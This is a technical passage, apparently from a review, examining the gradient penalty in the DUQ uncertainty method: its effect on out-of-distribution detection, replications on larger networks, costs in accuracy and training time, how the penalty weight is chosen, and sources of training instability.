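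The NotMNIST column also shows how fragile the choice of λ was. The AUROC is 0.946 both at λ = 0.05, the best setting for MNIST, and at λ = 0.5, the worst. Van Amersfoort and colleagues considered the selection method reasonable because the best NotMNIST result coincided with the best MNIST result, but the two settings tied on NotMNIST to three decimals. They did warn that one unfamiliar dataset cannot reliably stand in for another.

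Most of DUQ's advantage on this pair came with the change to kernel scores and the training that goes with them, not from the penalty. An ordinary softmax network with the same architecture had an AUROC of 0.843, and an ensemble of five such networks had 0.861. DUQ without a penalty reached 0.948, a gain of 0.105 over the single softmax network, compared with 0.112 for DUQ with the penalty.

Gao and Zeng's re-run at λ = 0.05 gave an AUROC of 0.940 on MNIST and 0.950 on NotMNIST, which they took as confirmation of the published results. However, the MNIST figure is below the original average for DUQ without a penalty, and they did not train an unpenalised network on this pair for comparison.

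### CIFAR-10 against SVHN

The penalty made a much larger difference on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a network of 18 layers with residual connections. They chose the penalty's weight, λ, without any unfamiliar data, based on how well DUQ's uncertainty separated correct from incorrect predictions on validation images. They assumed that a weight chosen this way would also work well for detecting house numbers, and this held in their experiment.

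The penalised version used λ = 0.5, a weight that had worsened detection of MNIST. On this pair it raised the AUROC from 0.861 ± 0.032 to 0.927 ± 0.013, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. The smaller spread suggests that the penalty also made the result depend less on the random start. Gao and Zeng found the same pattern with the released code. Their AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.916 and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.4%. They report single values without a spread, so their smaller gain may be due to chance, but it is direct, independent support for the original finding.

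van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more on CIFAR-10 because images of the same class vary more. A network has to bring very different pictures of dogs to the same centroid, and in learning to do so it may also bring other things there. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Even with the penalty, the network's kernel scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlapped to some extent. Most CIFAR-10 test images scored close to 1, while the SVHN images were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If the spread were exactly even, one in ten SVHN images would score above 0.9.

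The two image experiments look quite different once the softmax network is set beside DUQ with and without the penalty:

| Model | AUROC, FashionMNIST against MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ, λ = 0 | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with penalty | 0.955 (λ = 0.05) | 0.927 (λ = 0.5) |

On CIFAR-10, unpenalised DUQ was worse than softmax by 0.045. The penalty added 0.066, about two thirds of which offset that deficit, so DUQ ended 0.021 ahead. An ensemble of three softmax networks did about as well as penalised DUQ, at 0.926. An ensemble of five did slightly better, at 0.933, and was also more accurate, at 95.2%.

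Gao and Zeng showed that how uncertainty is computed from a trained network can matter as much as the penalty. Without retraining, they averaged the scores of the two nearest centroids instead of using only the highest score, and the AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.94 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 the same change lowered it from 0.916 to 0.864, and averaging four scores lowered it to 0.644.

### Re-runs on larger networks

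The papers proposing two newer methods, DUE and DDU, later re-ran DUQ as a baseline on a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer network with many more channels per layer than usual. In the DUE experiments, by van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUQ had an accuracy of 94.9% and an AUROC of 0.940 on SVHN, compared with 96.2% and 0.932 for softmax. These are averages of five runs, and the two AUROCs have standard errors of 0.003 and 0.008, so the difference of 0.008 between them is less than its own standard error. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.967, so DUQ did not come close to an ensemble here, though it had on the ResNet-18.

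In the DDU experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues tested four networks and averaged the results over 25 runs. Besides SVHN, they used two sets of unfamiliar images that look more like CIFAR-10 than SVHN does: CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other kinds of object, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of a large photograph collection. Each table cell gives the softmax result first and DUQ's second.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
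|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 95.98 / 94.60 | 0.944 / 0.937 | 0.894 / 0.859 | 0.884 / 0.868 |
| ResNet-50 | 95.04 / 94.05 | 0.938 / 0.931 | 0.889 / 0.839 | 0.883 / 0.843 |
| ResNet-110 | 95.08 / 94.32 | 0.931 / 0.940 | 0.887 / 0.862 | 0.881 / 0.852 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.16 / 95.02 | 0.940 / 0.947 | 0.876 / 0.874 | 0.870 / 0.867 |

DUQ did better than softmax on SVHN with two of the four networks and worse with the other two, always by less than 0.01. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it did worse with all four, by a tiny amount for the DenseNet but by as much as 0.05 for the ResNet-50.

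The re-runs undermine the claim that DUQ, even with the penalty, detects unfamiliar images better than an ordinary classifier. They do not contradict the finding that the penalty helps DUQ, because neither paper lists results for DUQ without it (λ = 0). DUQ might have done much worse on these networks without the penalty, as it did on the ResNet-18.

### Why the advantage over softmax disappeared

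Most of the change on SVHN comes from a stronger softmax baseline. The softmax AUROC rose from 0.906 in the original experiment to 0.932 in the DUE re-run and 0.944 in the DDU re-run on the larger Wide ResNet. DUQ's AUROC was 0.927, 0.940 and 0.937 in the same three experiments.

Mukhoti and colleagues used a different size of network and also trained their softmax networks for 350 passes through the data, compared with 75 in the original experiment. Even the two softmax results on the Wide ResNet differ by 0.012, which is more than the gap between softmax and DUQ in either paper. Training details could therefore determine which method performs better on SVHN.

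Tuning may also have limited DUQ's performance. Mukhoti and colleagues used the training set-up from the SNGP paper and the hyperparameters from the original DUQ paper, which suited a ResNet-18. The FashionMNIST results show that a value of λ that works well in one experiment can do harm in another, so it may have needed adjusting for each of the four networks. Van Amersfoort co-wrote all three papers, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely, but the re-runs aren't independent replications.

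Gao and Zeng raised an objection about the architecture. A residual block computes $x + g(x)$, where $g$ is the part that learns. In one dimension its slope is $1 + g'(x)$, so a penalty that forced the slope to be exactly 1 would push $g'$ to zero, and the block could learn only to add a constant. DUQ's penalty applies to the summed kernel scores at the end of the network, so it does not impose this on each block. The penalty helped on the ResNet-18, which has residual connections. DUQ came closest to softmax on every measure with the DenseNet, which joins its layers' outputs side by side instead of adding them, but one network is too little evidence to support the objection.

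### What one pair of datasets can show

In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests of the ResNet-110, DUQ scored higher than softmax on SVHN (0.940 to 0.931) but lower on CIFAR-100 (0.862 to 0.887). SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in almost every respect, including colours, shapes and backgrounds. A network can respond to many of these differences without being sensitive to the ones that distinguish a familiar kind of object from a new kind. The gain from 0.861 to 0.927 is therefore good evidence that the penalty helped a ResNet-18 distinguish house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs in general.

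DUQ's score may also work especially poorly when the familiar images are ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous image's features lie between two centroids, and the kernel score falls so quickly with distance that the image seems far from both. Suppose the one-feature kernel from the earlier example, with a length scale of 0.1, has two centroids 0.4 apart. An image halfway between them is 0.2 from each and scores $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ for both classes. An unfamiliar image 0.2 beyond one of the centroids has the same highest score, so DUQ rates the two images as equally uncertain. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, although training can express ambiguity by moving centroids closer together.

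Mukhoti and colleagues tested this in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which images people should label next. Their pool contained sixty ambiguous digits for every clear one. A useful score must rank new and informative images above those that are merely ambiguous. DUQ did markedly worse than DDU or an ensemble that scored images by the disagreement among its members.

Users may want more from an uncertainty estimate than detection. Gao and Zeng criticised the original paper for not measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the Wide ResNet, Mukhoti and colleagues found an average mismatch of 1.55 percentage points for DUQ and 0.85 for softmax, after a standard correction. On the DenseNet, the two were almost equal.

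In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested a harder form of calibration by checking whether uncertainty rose with the number of errors as images were increasingly corrupted. They compared methods including DUQ, SNGP and DDU, and concluded that poor calibration under such shifts undermines the practical value of many methods of this kind. They also found that some ways of regularising the features were only weakly related to OOD detection.

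### Datasets with more classes

Mukhoti and colleagues left DUQ out of their experiments with CIFAR-100 as the training set because training did not converge. They attributed this to DUQ's class-by-class loss. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the penalty helps DUQ with more than ten classes.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same difficulty with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, but attributes it to the gradient penalty. The researchers replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation and at first trained DUQ on top of a pretrained feature extractor. They then managed to train the whole network by choosing the settings carefully. The fully trained version had an AUROC of 0.887 ± 0.063 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, compared with 0.829 for an ensemble.

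This result counts against the view that the loss alone makes training on a hundred classes impossible. The researchers also adjusted other settings, so it does not prove that the penalty was at fault. The network that achieved the AUROC of 0.887 had no gradient penalty, so that score is not evidence in the penalty's favour.

The problem also limited a later, much broader comparison. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and ran eighteen of them on ImageNet. They tested the other, DUQ, only on CIFAR-10 because of "memory and stability issues".

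## What does smoothness cost in accuracy and computing time?

On CIFAR-10, DUQ's gradient penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and made training take almost four times as long. Without the penalty, DUQ matched an ordinary softmax network on both FashionMNIST (92.4% each) and CIFAR-10 (94.2% against 94.1%), so the kernel scores weren't responsible for the lost accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had expected some loss and used a toy problem to explain why.

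### A label that depends on only one input

The toy problem has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, with a small fraction of labels flipped at random. As in the earlier plane example, the best classifier uses only $x_1$, but a detector can flag the point $(1, 1000)$ only if the features still depend on $x_2$.

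Keeping $x_2$ in the features would do no harm if the output layer gave it a weight of exactly zero, but training on a finite dataset rarely produces that. If a linear classifier learns to use the sign of $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, its boundary is off by 5.7 degrees, so it disagrees with the best classifier on 3.2% of ordinary points. With a hundred irrelevant inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, the boundary is off by 45 degrees and the disagreement rises to 25%. Images vary in many ways that don't affect the label, such as lighting and background, and a network that has to represent all of this variation has more chances to make such errors.

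DUQ's classification loss discourages sensitivity to $x_2$ even when that sensitivity doesn't affect accuracy. For example, an extractor might have two features. The first is 1 or $-1$, depending on the class, and the second is $a x_2$, where $a$ sets how sensitive the extractor is to the irrelevant input. The centroids are at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the length scale $\sigma$ is 0.1 as before. The score for the correct class is then $e^{-25a^2x_2^2}$, and the average classification loss on the training distribution is very nearly $25a^2$.

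| Sensitivity $a$ | Average classification loss | Highest score at $(1, 5)$ | Highest score at $(1, 1000)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0 |

A tiny sensitivity is enough to flag $x_2 = 1000$ and adds almost nothing to the loss. Flagging $x_2 = 5$, which is also very unusual, takes about ten times the sensitivity and adds about a hundred times as much loss. The predicted class stays the same in both cases because $x_2$ lowers both scores by the same factor. Training will still shrink $a$ to reduce the loss unless another term in the objective prevents it. Preventing it therefore adds more loss when the detector has to catch subtler departures.

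Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what $x_2$ measures, as the earlier examples of a medical reading and a distant planet's temperature showed. van Amersfoort and colleagues find it natural to prefer the decision of a generative model, which models the inputs themselves and so would treat $(1, 1000)$ as abnormal whatever the label depends on. They also suggest building known invariances into the network. For example, their convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so an object's position has little influence on its predicted class. This removes irrelevant variation, but it requires knowing in advance what is irrelevant. Position doesn't matter when classifying photographs of dogs, but on an assembly line a misplaced part may be the fault an inspector is looking for.

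### When smoothness improves accuracy

A penalty with a target of zero has the opposite effect on the toy problem. It adds to the loss whenever the network responds to either input. Responding to $x_1$ reduces the classification loss by more than it increases the penalty, but responding to $x_2$ doesn't reduce the classification loss, so the weight on $x_2$ shrinks. For a linear classifier, penalising the squared gradient of the logit is identical to weight decay, a standard regulariser that penalises the sum of the squared weights. This is one way to understand why Drucker and LeCun expected their penalty to improve accuracy on new data.

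Rosca and colleagues take a more general argument for deep networks from a 2017 paper by Jure Sokolić and colleagues. The paper bounds the generalisation error, the gap between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data, using the margin in input space, which is an example's distance from the decision boundary. Ordinary training increases the margin only in the outputs, but if the Jacobian is limited, a margin in the outputs guarantees one in input space. Suppose the correct logit is 2 above the next highest, and this difference can change by at most 4 per unit of distance in the input. The example must then be at least 0.5 from the decision boundary. If the difference could change by 40 per unit, the guaranteed distance would be only 0.05. Sokolić and colleagues also found gains in accuracy on standard image datasets.

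How much an explicit penalty adds probably depends on the rest of the training recipe. Rosca and colleagues note that early stopping, dropout (switching off random units during training), weight decay and data augmentation also encourage smoothness, though researchers usually justify them in other ways. A modern baseline is therefore already smoother than a network trained without them. Rosca and colleagues also cite experiments in which too much smoothness hurt, with accuracy dropping significantly once the Lipschitz constant became too low.

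DUQ's accuracy on FashionMNIST did not improve at any penalty weight, but this result does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because the penalty also increases small gradients.

A zero-target penalty can improve accuracy and worsen OOD detection for the same reason. In the toy problem, the penalty removes $x_2$ from the features, which helps classification but also makes $(1, 1000)$ look like training data. Evidence that smoothness improves generalisation is therefore no reason to expect it to improve uncertainty estimates.

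### Where the limit applies, and in what units

The loss of accuracy also depends on where in the input space a regulariser acts. Rosca and colleagues compared two regularisers on 50 points from the two-moons dataset, using a four-layer network. One was a gradient penalty applied around the training data. The other was spectral normalisation, which limited every layer to a stretching factor of 1 and so constrained the network over the whole plane. With the gradient penalty, the network could still separate the two crescents, but spectral normalisation severely reduced its accuracy.

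To measure how steep each trained network was in different places, the researchers also divided the plane into 2,500 cells, drew 2,500 random pairs of points in each, and recorded the largest ratio of output change to input change. The gradient penalty had its strongest effect near the data, whereas spectral normalisation flattened the function everywhere. With the gradient penalty, individual layers could still stretch distances a lot, because the penalty applies to the network as a whole and training can still make one layer steep and another shallow.

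This explains how a layer-wise limit can waste capacity, but the constraints compared weren't equally strong. Spectral normalisation enforces its limit strictly, while the gradient penalty is a term in the loss, so a model can incur some penalty if that allows a better fit. A gradient penalty with a much larger weight might also have damaged the fit.

The damage from spectral normalisation largely disappeared when Rosca and colleagues raised the limit to 10 or rescaled the data. Multiplying all the inputs by ten makes the gap between the crescents ten times as wide, so a slope of 1 produces the same change in output across the gap as a slope of 10 did before. How strict a Lipschitz constant of 1 is therefore depends on the units of the input. DUQ's target for the gradient also depends on them. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, a network that computes the same function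 of the image has gradients 255 times smaller. van Amersfoort and colleagues rescaled each colour channel using its mean and standard deviation in the training set, so their target of 1 and their values of $\lambda$ apply to inputs scaled that way.

A limit on slope can lower a network's confidence without changing its classifications, so it is less obvious why it should affect accuracy. If the nearest points of the two classes are 0.2 apart, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can output 0.1 at one and $-0.1$ at the other, which gives the correct class a probability of about 0.52 in each case. With a constant of 10, the outputs can be 1 and $-1$, and the probability rises to 0.73. Both networks classify the two points correctly.

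### Can a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 be as accurate?

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) generalise this observation in *Pay attention to your loss*. Any ordinary network $g$ has some Lipschitz constant $L$, even if nobody knows its value. Dividing all the logits by $L$ gives a new network, $f = g/L$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The largest logit is still the largest, so $f$ makes the same prediction as $g$ for every input and has the same accuracy. Limiting the Lipschitz constant therefore restricts how steep the function is, but not the shape of the decision boundary.

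They blame the usual loss for the poor reputation of these networks. For two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, the cross-entropy is

$$-\log \sigma\big(y\,\tau f(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the factor $\tau$, which they call the temperature, is 1 by default. An ordinary network can make its outputs as large as it needs, so $\tau$ hardly matters. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot do this, and $\tau$ then determines which errors the training tolerates.

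Suppose such a network can either classify a difficult example correctly with $yf = 0.1$, or misclassify it with $yf = -0.1$ in exchange for raising an easy example from 0.1 to 0.3. With $\tau = 1$, the misclassification adds 0.100 to the loss and the change in the easy example subtracts 0.090, so the same change in a second easy example would make the total loss lower than if the network had classified the difficult example correctly. With $\tau = 100$, the misclassification adds 10 and the change in the easy example subtracts less than 0.0001. A higher temperature therefore makes training concentrate on getting examples onto the right side of the boundary.

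As $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss becomes a straight line, and training maximises the average of $yf(x)$, which is the objective of the critic in a Wasserstein GAN. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be almost useless, with an error arbitrarily close to one half even when the two classes don't overlap.

Their experiments support the argument about capacity. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. This shows that the network could memorise arbitrary labels, but it is little evidence of accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10 with the real labels, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy with a well-chosen loss. That is about six percentage points below the softmax ResNet-18 in the DUQ experiments, but the small network had only about 0.4 million weights and used no residual connections,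 batch normalisation or dropout, so the difference can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

Raising the temperature gives back the freedom that the constraint removed, because a Lipschitz limit of 1 with $\tau = 100$ is mathematically the same as a limit of 100 with $\tau = 1$. In experiments on CIFAR-10, higher temperatures let the network fit the training set better, but it needed more data to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. At low temperatures, the gap was small and accuracy levelled off early.

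More recent work suggests that the disadvantage persists in practice, at least on harder datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, write that Lipschitz-constrained models often underfit even CIFAR-100 and do markedly worse on ImageNet. Most of these models had 32 million weights or fewer, and making them larger soon stopped helping. The paper's new architecture continues to improve at one to two billion weights and is more accurate than its predecessors. This comparison is only with other constrained networks, so it doesn't show that the gap to ordinary networks has closed.

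The two positions are compatible, because Béthune and colleagues prove that an accurate network exists, while Hu and colleagues describe the networks that training has produced so far. Part of the gap also arises because researchers mostly use these networks to certify robustness, which means guaranteeing that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the prediction. The guaranteed size grows with the top logit's lead over the next highest, so they choose losses that favour large leads. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, that the settings that certify larger changes also reduce ordinary accuracy more, so someone who wanted only accuracy would choose different settings. (Their temperature setting divides the logits, so a high temperature corresponds to a low $\tau$.)

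Architecture accounts for another part. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention, the central operation of transformer networks, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so designers have to replace it or do without it. When each layer's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1, simple stacks of ReLU layers lose steepness and cannot represent even the absolute value function at its full slope. This may have contributed to the poor fit on two moons. Residual connections remove this obstacle in theory, since a 2025 proof shows that constrained residual ReLU networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, the question is still open for functions with several outputs. Béthune and colleagues describe efficient training as an active research problem.

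The rescaling argument also applies to distance-based uncertainty. If a DUQ network's features, centroids and length scale $\sigma$ are all divided by $L$, every kernel score stays the same. Limiting the extractor's largest stretching factor to 1 therefore doesn't by itself guarantee good uncertainty estimates. Their quality depends on the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest, which doesn't change when the features are divided by a constant.

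### Training time

van Amersfoort and colleagues timed one epoch, or pass through the training data, on a single graphics card, a 1080 Ti. The last column of the table multiplies their figures by the 75 epochs of their CIFAR-10 experiment.

| Model | Seconds per epoch | Time for 75 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 21 | 26 minutes |
| DUQ without the penalty | 27 | 34 minutes |
| DUQ with the penalty | 103 | 2 hours 9 minutes |
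| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 105 | 2 hours 11 minutes |

The penalty alone adds 76 seconds per epoch, which makes DUQ about as slow to train as an ensemble of five networks. Training three softmax networks would take 63 seconds per epoch, and an ensemble of three trained on CIFAR-10 detected images of house numbers as well as DUQ did.

Extra matrix multiplications explain part of the slowdown. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, an ordinary backward pass takes about two, because each layer needs one multiplication to find the gradient for its weights and another to pass the gradient to the layer below. An ordinary training step therefore takes about three units. With the penalty, each step also computes the gradient with respect to the input after the forward pass. This takes one more unit, because it needs only the multiplications that pass gradients down. The final backward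 pass then differentiates through both the forward pass and this gradient computation, at two units each, which brings the total to about six units, twice that of ordinary training.

The measured increase from 27 to 103 seconds is nearly fourfold, so this count explains only part of it. Training must also keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass in memory until the second has used them, and software for second derivatives tends to be less optimised than software for first derivatives. Either could explain the rest, but van Amersfoort and colleagues did not break down the time.

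The gradient penalty adds computing time only during training, because predictions don't need the input gradient. DUQ takes about 25% longer than a softmax network to make a prediction and is about four times as fast as the ensemble of five. It is therefore best suited to systems that train rarely and make many predictions or need them quickly.

Methods that constrain the weights can be much faster to train than those that penalise gradients. In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues call DUQ's gradient penalty slow to compute and report that DUE, which uses spectral normalisation, runs 3% slower than a softmax network on CIFAR-10. Stricter constraints take more computing time. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 usually rely on orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths exactly, and Hu and colleagues describe the usual ways of keeping the matrices orthogonal as a major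 obstacle to larger models. Their own method needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per update.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Researchers cannot choose $\lambda$ by accuracy, because the penalty tends to lower accuracy. They also cannot tune $\lambda$ on the unfamiliar test images, because anyone who had those images in advance could instead train a classifier to tell them from the familiar ones.

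Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for FashionMNIST by how well DUQ detected a third dataset, which contained letters. This method measures the right ability, but it works only if the third dataset is unfamiliar in the same way as the inputs the system will later meet. In the toy problem, a third dataset with extreme values of $x_2$ would favour a suitable $\lambda$, while one that differed only in some other input would give no information about $x_2$. Letters and digits are both greyscale shapes on a plain background, which makes this an easy case, but detection performance on the letters still did not distinguish the best weight from the worst. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no reasonable third dataset for a rare traffic situation or a scan that shows a new disease.

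For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues relied instead on how well DUQ's uncertainty separated mistakes from correct answers on familiar images. They prefer this method because it doesn't require guessing what future inputs will look like. However, it relies on few examples, since a network with 94% accuracy makes only about 600 mistakes on their 10,000 validation images.

A more serious objection is that novelty does not cause the mistakes on familiar images. Many CIFAR-10 mistakes involve cats and dogs that nobody could tell apart at 32 by 32 pixels, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the toy problem, mistakes come from flipped labels and from points near the boundary, and neither depends much on $x_2$. An extractor that discards $x_2$ would therefore do at least as well by this measure as one that keeps it, so the measure gives no reason to choose the sensitive one. The chosen weight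 did work well for detecting house numbers, but that result covers only one pair of datasets.

A sensible compromise would be to use several third datasets that differ from the familiar data in different ways, and to check that the chosen weight doesn't make DUQ worse at detecting its own errors. The choice of $\lambda$ also interacts with the length scale $\sigma$, because both affect how steep the kernel scores are. van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $\sigma$ first, without the penalty, so their value may not be the best for the penalised network.

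A penalty weight that suits one network can be wrong for another. Rosca and colleagues trained two unregularised networks on MNIST with different learning rates (the size of each update to the network's parameters). Both had the same test accuracy, but one was smoother throughout training, so the same penalty would have restricted them to different degrees. Repeating the search for each new network is slow. Trying the six non-zero penalty weights from the FashionMNIST experiment once each on CIFAR-10 would take about 13 hours on the same graphics card, compared with 26 minutes to train one softmax network.

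## Why can the loss explode, and what prevents it?

Researchers who tried both techniques found gradient penalties harder to train with than spectral normalisation, but they published little detail. In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues write that training stability depends on the penalty's weight in the loss, and they call DUQ's penalty "difficult to optimize". Mukhoti and colleagues write that spectral normalisation makes training more stable and that gradient penalties cause difficulties in networks with residual connections. The two papers share authors, so they may well draw on the same experience.

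For the residual connections, Mukhoti and colleagues cite the SNGP paper, in which Liu and colleagues raise the same objection as Gao and Zeng, that the penalty can leave residual blocks with almost nothing to learn. That would be a different problem from an exploding loss. Liu and colleagues successfully trained DUQ on a Wide ResNet, which has residual connections. Over ten random seeds, it averaged 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.0% and 79.8% for an ordinary network. They also trained it on top of BERT, a language model, to match users' requests to 150 services.

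Those results matter because the three other groups mentioned earlier had trouble training DUQ on more than ten classes. Their reports don't show that the loss exploded, though. When a run doesn't converge, its loss may grow without limit or just stop falling. Clear first-hand accounts of a DUQ loss growing to infinity or becoming NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) are hard to find, so the explanations below are mostly inferences about what can go wrong.

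### A runaway with one weight

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. Take a network with a single weight, $f(x) = wx$, whose slope is $w$, and ignore the classification loss. The penalty in the form that the DUQ paper prints is $\lambda(w^2 - 1)^2$. Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate $\eta$ times the derivative at each step, which gives

$$w \leftarrow w\,\big[1 - 4\eta\lambda(w^2 - 1)\big].$$

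Let $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty coefficient that DUQ used on CIFAR-10, and $\eta = 0.05$, the default learning rate in the method's public code, *Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ)* (van Amersfoort, 2020). From $w = 2$, the weight goes to 1.4, then 1.27, and settles at 1. From $w = 5$, it goes to $-7$, then 26.6, then about $-1{,}853$. The derivative grows with the cube of the weight, so the first step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started, where the derivative is larger. After two more steps, the weight is around $10^{25}$ in magnitude and its penalty is too large for a 32-bit number. Two steps later, the computer subtracts infinity from infinity and the weight becomes NaN.

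The runaway begins when

$$\lvert w \rvert > \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}},$$

which is about 4.58 for these settings. Doubling $\lambda$ to 1 lowers the threshold to 3.32, and reducing it to 0.05 raises the threshold to 14.2. This fits the remark in the DUE paper about the penalty's weight. Only the product $\eta\lambda$ matters here, so a high learning rate is as dangerous as a heavy penalty.

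Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one, narrows the safe range. A weight that starts at 4 is safe under plain gradient descent, although it ends at $-1$. With a momentum of 0.9, as in the public code, the same weight goes to $-2$, $-6.8$, 19.6 and about $-712$.

Other smoothness constraints are also sensitive to momentum. Rosca and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to GAN critics on CIFAR-10 and found that high momentum slowed convergence and made the results more sensitive to the other settings. They also note that weight clipping in Wasserstein GANs worked only with little or no momentum. They argue more generally that a smoothness constraint affects how training proceeds as well as the function it produces.

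### The public code uses a gentler formula

The DUQ paper squares the length of the gradient before subtracting the target. van Amersfoort's code subtracts 1 from the unsquared length and then squares the difference, as Gulrajani and colleagues did. The one-weight penalty becomes $\lambda(\lvert w \rvert - 1)^2$, and with the same settings each step moves a positive weight 5% of the way towards 1, for example from 5 to 4.8 to 4.61. Gradient descent then converges from any starting weight except zero.

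The difference is large for the kernel scores too. At the steepest point of the earlier one-feature kernel, where the slope is 6.07, the printed formula gives a penalty of about $1{,}280\lambda$ and the code gives about $26\lambda$. The code's default settings largely follow the paper, so the published experiments probably used the code's smaller penalty. If so, the earlier comparison on two moons was less uneven than it would have been under the printed formulas. For a gradient of length 3, the code's two-sided penalty is $4\lambda$ and its one-sided penalty is $2\lambda$, instead of $64\lambda$ and $8\lambda$. The two-sided form still smooths more strongly, so the comparison remains confounded.

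The loss can still explode in a deep network with the gentler formula. In a chain of layers, the slope is the product of the layers' weights, so the derivative for one weight includes all the others as factors. The table gives the size of $w$ above which plain gradient descent diverges in a chain where every layer multiplies its input by the same weight $w$, with $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ as before.

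| Layers | Printed formula | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.68 | 6.40 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.24 |

With ten layers, the formulas differ little. A start just below the threshold can fail in a different way. Under the code's formula, ten weights of 1.2 all jump to about $-0.14$. The slope of the whole chain and all further updates are then almost zero, so the penalty stays at $\lambda$ and training stalls.

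The loss is less likely to explode in real networks than in this chain, because batch normalisation cancels any overall scaling of the weights in the layer before it. But the chain still shows why a penalty that is harmless in a shallow network can become unstable in a deep one.

### Kernels, centroids and batches

Centroid drift, which weight decay fixed, is the only source of instability that van Amersfoort and colleagues document for DUQ itself. The likely cause is a feedback loop. The loss falls when features move away from the centroids of the wrong classes, and the centroids follow because they are averages of the features. The gradient penalty is not part of this loop, but the loop would affect it, because larger features are also steeper when the input and the length scale stay the same.

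A small length scale can destabilise the classification loss even without a penalty. This is again an inference from one feature. Suppose the feature is $x + b$, with $b$ adjustable, and let $u$ be its distance from a fixed centroid. The loss for the correct class is $u^2/2\sigma^2$, and one step of gradient descent gives

$$u \leftarrow u\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance by $-4$. At this learning rate, the distance grows with each step for any length scale below about 0.16. The public code reduces this effect by averaging the classification loss over the ten classes, which changes the factor from $-4$ to 0.5, and by averaging the squared distance over 512 entries, so each entry moves less.

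The derivative of the penalty also depends on a second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. Near the centre of the kernel, with $\sigma = 0.1$, moving the feature by only 0.01 takes the slope from 0 to about 1. At $u = 0.02$ the slope is 1.96, and the gentler penalty, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pushes it lower. A single step then moves the feature to about $-4.5$, 45 length scales from the centroid. The real kernel averages over 512 entries, which makes it about 23 times flatter at its steepest point, so this example overstates the danger. It still shows that curvature can cause an overshoot even where the slope is modest.

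After such a jump, the kernel score is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The formula then gives a loss of about 1,000, but PyTorch, the library the code uses, limits the logarithm in this loss to at least $-100$. The kernel's slope also rounds to zero, so neither the classification loss nor the penalty moves the feature back. In the public code, an overshoot may therefore stop the network from learning on some examples rather than produce an infinite loss.

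This flatness is a familiar problem with RBF units. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that a related type of network reached at most about 85% accuracy on MNIST with ordinary gradient descent, because the units are nearly flat far from their peaks. The paper's remedy was to train with artificial derivatives that stay larger there. The logarithm in DUQ's classification loss has a similar effect as long as the score has not rounded to zero. But the gradient penalty uses the scores without a logarithm, so it provides almost no gradient where the kernel is flat.

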